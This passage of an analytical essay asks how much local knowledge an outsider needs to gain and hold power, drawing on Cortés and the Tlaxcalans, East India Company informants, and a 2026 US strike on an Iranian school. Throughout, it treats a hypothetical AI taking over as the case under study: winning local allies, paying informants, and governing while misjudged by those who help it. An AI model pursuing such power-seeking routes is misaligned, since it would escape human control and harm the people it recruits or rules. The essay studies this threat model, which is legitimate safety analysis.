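Room to retry helps less if a failure can end the whole effort. Let *p* be the chance of success on each attempt and *s* the chance that a failed attempt makes further ones impossible. An AI that keeps trying for as long as it can will eventually succeed with probability

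p / (p + s(1 − p))

With *p* at 35%, eventual success is certain if failure never ends the effort. The chance of success falls to 73% if one failure in five ends the effort, and to 52% if half of them do. A programmer can usually run a failed program again, so *s* is close to zero. A commission that catches a company misleading it may refuse to deal with that company again, so *s* is much higher.

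These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that all ten facts come from one directory, which has a 90% chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong. The plan then succeeds 90% of the time, far more often than before. But checks and backups that use the same directory don't help, because they are wrong whenever the original facts are.

### Cortés and the people who knew Mexico

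Hernán Cortés is the best-known example of an outsider who won without knowing much in advance. When he landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, he had heard rumours of a rich empire but knew little about its weapons or tactics. Two years later he had taken its capital, Tenochtitlan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, concludes in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region it knew very little about at the start. He expects that a superhuman AI, like Cortés, would be good at learning along the way.

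Cortés soon gained local knowledge because people who knew the country joined him. He first fought and then allied with the people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcalans supplied food, shelter, tens of thousands of experienced warriors, and knowledge of the land and of how local armies fought. A native woman, Malintzin, interpreted for him. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors by the final assault in 1521, so around 99% of his army was local.

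Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better. This is a reasonable argument that local knowledge wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that Cortés could have succeeded without any. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was strategic and diplomatic skill, which they had gained from earlier conquests, while the people they attacked had no comparable experience. If so, a general skill explains much of Cortés's success, but he used it partly to win over people who had the local knowledge.

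It isn't clear that the victory belonged mainly to the Spaniards. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* finds that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. On that account, the Tlaxcalans used Cortés against their old enemy at least as much as he used them.

In return, the Tlaxcalans gained some autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" within the Spanish empire, and they spent the rest of the century defending that autonomy. They had probably expected more. As Carballo explains, a dominant city-state in the region usually taxed the states it defeated but otherwise let them govern themselves, whereas Spain wanted direct control. The Tlaxcalans knew far more about Mexico than Cortés did, but they misjudged their ally. People who agreed to help an AI could misjudge it in a similar way.

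Later records of the alliance are also unreliable. An illustration in the *Historia de Tlaxcala*, which its compiler took to the Spanish king, shows local people welcoming Cortés with turkeys and other food. The Huamantla Map, painted by the neighbouring Otomi, shows Spanish horsemen beheading people during the same encounter. Tlaxcala wanted favours from Spain, so it had a reason to leave out the fighting.

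Disease may explain part of the conquest. One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that smallpox had killed many Aztec soldiers and commanders before the final assault. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three history books. The post also gives the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. Plague played no part in his conquests, but he too relied on local allies, and he only had to hold ports, which takes less local knowledge than governing an empire.

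Three famous successes also can't show how often ignorant outsiders fail. Kokotajlo replies that the conquistadors had few failures. A fair test would still have to include other invaders, some of whom did badly.

### Informants in British India

The British conquest of India is a better comparison, because the same invader did well in some places and badly in others. The East India Company, a trading firm that became a government, began with patchy knowledge of India that was useful mainly for business. Bayly, in *Empire and Information* (1997), argues that it won control of northern India by recruiting people who already collected information there. They included runners, who carried messages and spied for Indian rulers, and *munshis*, secretaries who handled official correspondence.

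Before a war with Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, a munshi told his British employer that two Maratha leaders were planning to ally with Tipu, according to *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web?* (2019). The munshi had heard this from a friend who served a rival power, so the employer got the information without needing such a friend himself.

In Nepal, Burma and Punjab, British armies and diplomats had much less success. Bayly attributes this to their inability to get into local information networks, according to Roque's (2016) review of his book. That is good evidence that knowledge mattered, but these places also differed from northern India in terrain and distance from British bases. In *All ears to the ground* (Times Higher Education, 1997), the historian David Arnold expects historians to keep debating how far British rule rested on coercion and how far on communication. Britain still annexed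 Punjab in 1849 and the last part of Burma in the 1880s, so poor information may have delayed conquest there but didn't prevent it. Nepal remained independent.

The informants were well paid for the time. Bayly's earlier article gives 300 rupees a month as the usual rate for senior writers and agents, and one official's family received a large estate. But *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web?* finds that the munshis seem to have borne most of the risks, because they faced resentment at Indian courts while the Company worried about whether it could hold them accountable. The British depended on people they didn't trust, and an AI that paid residents for information would have a similar problem, although it could compare many more reports than a colonial officer.

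Britain's worst failure of information came in 1857, long after it had conquered northern India, when it did not anticipate a large rebellion there. This was partly because the British had misunderstood what informants told them. Roque writes that after 1830 the administration increasingly put its own supposedly superior knowledge above that of Indian informants. Earlier rulers had also learned about their subjects by marrying into local families and sharing their religion. The British had no good substitute for these ties, and they missed most of the gossip in the bazaars.

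Waves of fear about well-poisoners, religious fanatics and criminal brotherhoods spread where British officials knew least. Bayly calls these "information panics". A ruler who knows too little can therefore waste effort on dangers that barely exist and miss a real one.

The British still defeated the rebellion. According to Roque, they survived only because the electric telegraph let them communicate internationally. A technology that worked almost anywhere made up for some of the missing local knowledge, though only after a great deal of bloodshed. But the Company lost its power in 1858, when the British Crown took over its territories.

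### A school in Minab

Someone with enough force can act on bad local information without anybody's cooperation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that counted at least 123 children among the dead. Estimates of the total death toll range from about 150 to 175.

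President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible but provided no evidence, ProPublica reported. A day later, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking next to the school. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. According to those findings, US forces had been attacking a neighbouring Iranian base that had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

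The error in Minab could be found without going there. Commercially available satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but their reviews all relied on the same faulty data, and they never updated the database.

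The military could therefore have found the answer with little effort before the strike, without alerting anyone, but it did not check. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development platform contained such warnings.

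The role of AI is still in dispute. US officials told reporters that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform from Palantir, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Both statements could be true, in which case the staff were relying on a check that nobody had built.

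As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had published no official findings. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and Central Command then held on to it. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reports that by October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Much of what is known therefore comes from unnamed officials, and the full report could change it.

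The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets, according to The Decoder. If the information were right for 99% of 1,000 sites, it would be wrong for ten. Ten mistakes would ruin almost any plan in which every fact had to be right, but they wouldn't stop a bombing campaign. The attacker would kill people at those ten sites and lose almost no military strength, so it may have too little reason to check the information unless law or politics provides one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians.

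Earlier American air wars did similar harm. The New York Times describes how the territory of the Islamic State "crumbled under the weight of American bombing" while mistaken strikes killed civilians. In 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten members of one family, although officials said it had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs. American air power helped the Afghan government survive for years, but the government collapsed in 2021 as US forces withdrew.

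### Gaining an advantage, using it and governing

Gaining an advantage usually takes the least local knowledge. Money, software and weapons work in many places. Spanish metalworkers, for example, didn't have to know anything about Mexico to make the steel that Cortés took there. The markets, companies and national laws through which people acquire these things are also well documented, so the argument that an AI could choose a well-documented route is strongest here.

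Using an advantage against a particular opponent usually also requires local knowledge. Cortés needed to find out who hated the Aztecs, and the officers planning the Minab strikes needed to know what stood on one block. An AI might need less of this knowledge if it picked a different opponent or hired people who know the place. It might also begin with local help. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. AI advisers to a local faction would have that faction's knowledge from the start, so the gap in their own stored knowledge would hardly matter.

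Governing tends to require the most local knowledge, because a ruler can no longer choose the place. The data centre company can apply in 50 counties and build wherever it wins approval. Once it has built, it depends on one county's water, roads and taxes, and on commissioners whom voters can replace. If it must make one important local judgement a year, with a 95% chance of getting each one right, it has only about a 60% chance of going ten years without a mistake.

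How much local knowledge a ruler needs also depends on what the ruler wants. Soldiers can seize a harvest if they know where the grain is. To run decent schools in the same villages, officials need to know who can teach, which language the children speak and whether parents trust the government.

Rulers who leave local people in charge can get by with knowing less, but they then depend on those people. Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire, ruled for a time through an Inca emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though it failed to retake the capital. The East India Company placed representatives at the courts of Indian kingdoms that were independent in name. *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web?* argues that Indian experts were probably even more important in these kingdoms than in the territory the Company ruled directly.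 The Company had fewer people to manage in the kingdoms, but a mistake about any one of them could harm it more.

Power also makes some information easier to get. A government can demand records, pay informants and install cameras, and an AI could read all the resulting material, which no colonial office could do. An AI might be much better informed about the places it governed than the British were. But people have stronger reasons to hide things from a government than from a curious newcomer, and officials may report what their superiors want to hear. People may also use the government's own systems against it. Arnold notes that the rebels of 1857 spread their message through a new postal service and printing presses as well as placards and proclamations.
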